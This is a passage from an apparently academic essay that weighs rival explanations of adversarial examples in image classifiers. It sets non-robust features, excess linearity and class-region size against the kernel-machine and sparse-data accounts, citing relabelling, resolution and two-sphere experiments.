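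A training method that shrinks the regions without using adversarial photographs would help separate cause from effect. One candidate is Hein and colleagues' method, which teaches a network to be unsure about noise. If it reduced the regions' dimension but left photographs as easy to attack as before, large regions would look more like a symptom than a cause.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that their results count against the account based on non-robust features. They say robust networks do more than ignore certain features, because the whole region for each class becomes narrower. But the two accounts fit together well. A network that answers "cat" whenever a faint pattern is present will do so for any image carrying that pattern, including noise, so its region for cats will be enormous.

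### Which explanations are compatible with the kernel explanation

Domingos argues that trained networks are approximately kernel machines and that they fail because queries are far from the training points. None of the rival explanations conflicts with the first claim. A linear model is a kernel machine, and Tsilivis and Kempe found predictive but fragile features in tangent kernels. The bounds from concentration of measure apply to every classifier that meets their conditions, and the size of a class region does not depend on how we write the network's formula.

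Excess linearity conflicts most directly with the kernel-estimator explanation, which attributes errors to distance from the training data. Many small changes can add up to fool a linear model, however many training points surround the query. The two-sphere experiment also counts against distance as the cause. With 50 million training points in 500 dimensions, a typical query on the inner sphere is still about 1.2 from the nearest training point. The network nevertheless classified all 20 million test points correctly, and the errors that the attack found were on the same sphere.

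The account based on non-robust features rules out explanations that rely on pixel distance, but not ones that rely on a learned distance. In the relabelling experiment, each altered image is almost identical to its original but carries a different label. A kernel that was very local in pixel space would copy those labels, so its accuracy would be no better than chance when the new labels were random and close to zero when each class had a fixed new label. The network reached 63.3% and 43.7% in these two cases, so its own kernel must treat a dog altered towards "cat" as closer to real cats than it is in pixel space. If so, the non-robust features identify the directions that the kernel stretches, and the two explanations are largely the same. The features would then provide most of the explanation, because they give a reason for the stretching.

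The resolution experiment is harder to explain by sparse data. Shrinking all the pictures leaves their relative distances roughly unchanged, and the number of training pictures stayed the same. The training data were therefore about as sparse at 64 pixels as at 400, yet the networks tolerated only much smaller changes per value at 400. To defend the sparse-data explanation, one would have to show that the learned kernel became more sensitive as the number of pixels grew.

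Very large class regions are evidence against explanations based on local kernels in particular. Hein and colleagues proved that a Gaussian kernel classifier's predictions become maximally uncertain a few bandwidths from its data, so its confident regions stay near the training points. A neural network, by contrast, can confidently classify slightly altered noise as a cat. The tangent kernel of a ReLU network is not local and could produce such large regions, but then the usual reason for expecting failure far from the data no longer applies.

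Nearby training points seem to matter most in networks that already resist attacks. Yang and colleagues found that networks trained with three leading robust methods had much higher robust accuracy on training images than on test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap for two of the methods. Theory also suggests that robustness takes more data. Salvatore and colleagues cite a proof by Schmidt and co-workers that, in a simple Gaussian model, the number of examples needed for robust learning grows at least as fast as the square root of the dimension. A lack of nearby training points may therefore explain some of the errors that remain in robust networks, but it does not explain why conventionally trained networks fail on slightly altered training images.
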